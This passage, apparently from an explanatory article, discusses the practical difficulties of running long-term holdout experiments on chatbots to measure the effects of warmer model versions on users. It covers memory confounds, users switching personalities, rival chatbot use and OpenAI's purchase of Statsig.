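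Holdouts also need maintenance. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* (2022), a guide from a maker of A/B testing software, warns that a fault affecting only the holdout can ruin months of data if nobody notices. It recommends checking the group about once a month.

The company could instead give both groups each new model, but give the holdout a plainer, less flattering version. Kirk and colleagues used this approach on a small scale, with five versions of the same model. This design would isolate the effect of warmth, which is useful if warmth is the suspected cause, but it would not detect harm from other changes, such as a new memory feature.

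Users can also undo the assignment by choosing ChatGPT's "friendly" personality or asking any chatbot to behave like a close friend. When Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, models given their personality through a prompt moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while models whose internal calculations had been altered moved by less than a quarter of a point. A company that relied on prompts would have to compare people by the version it originally gave them, even if they had switched, and accept a smaller measured effect.

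Google isolates users' habits by giving both groups the same version at the end. Memory complicates this method for chatbots because the two groups' stored conversations may still differ. Someone who spent six months with a warm version could get warmer replies from the final version because its memory contains their shared jokes and confidences.

Clearing the chatbot's memory of every user would restore a fair comparison, but it would take away something people value and might break the habit the company wanted to measure. The company could instead randomize memory separately, as Kirk and colleagues did. Their participants clearly noticed the memory, but it had little effect on how much they liked the chatbot or on their health. The effects of four weeks of summaries may not be a good guide to those of several years of stored conversations.

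Use of rival chatbots also weakens the comparison. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 35% of participants used other assistants more than a few times a week. Zhao and colleagues could block rival services in the browsers of consenting participants, but OpenAI can't stop someone in a ChatGPT holdout from using Claude or Gemini. It could ask people which other chatbots they use and report separate results for those who use only ChatGPT. It would have to ask before the experiment starts, because an unappealing version might drive people to a competitor.

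### Tools for holdouts, but no published results

As of early December 2026, no chatbot maker appears to have published results from a long-term holdout. Companies may run them privately, as social media platforms did for years before outsiders learned what they found.

OpenAI has had suitable tools for such trials since at least September 2025, when it announced that it was buying Statsig, whose software it already used to test changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI buys analytics startup Statsig and makes its founder the CTO* puts the price at $1.1 billion, citing Bloomberg. Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, who had spent a decade at Meta, took charge of engineering for ChatGPT.

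Statsig explained in its 2022 guide how to run holdouts on 1% or 2% of users. In the guide's example from Facebook, a feature inviting viewers of game streams to join a community showed no effect on business metrics after four weeks but a double-digit gain after four months.

OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) emphasizes rapid experimentation and does not mention holdouts. Statsig's software would let OpenAI keep a group of ChatGPT users on a plainer version for six months. But the outcomes in its guide are mostly revenue, retention and other business metrics, so someone would still have to decide to ask those users about loneliness.
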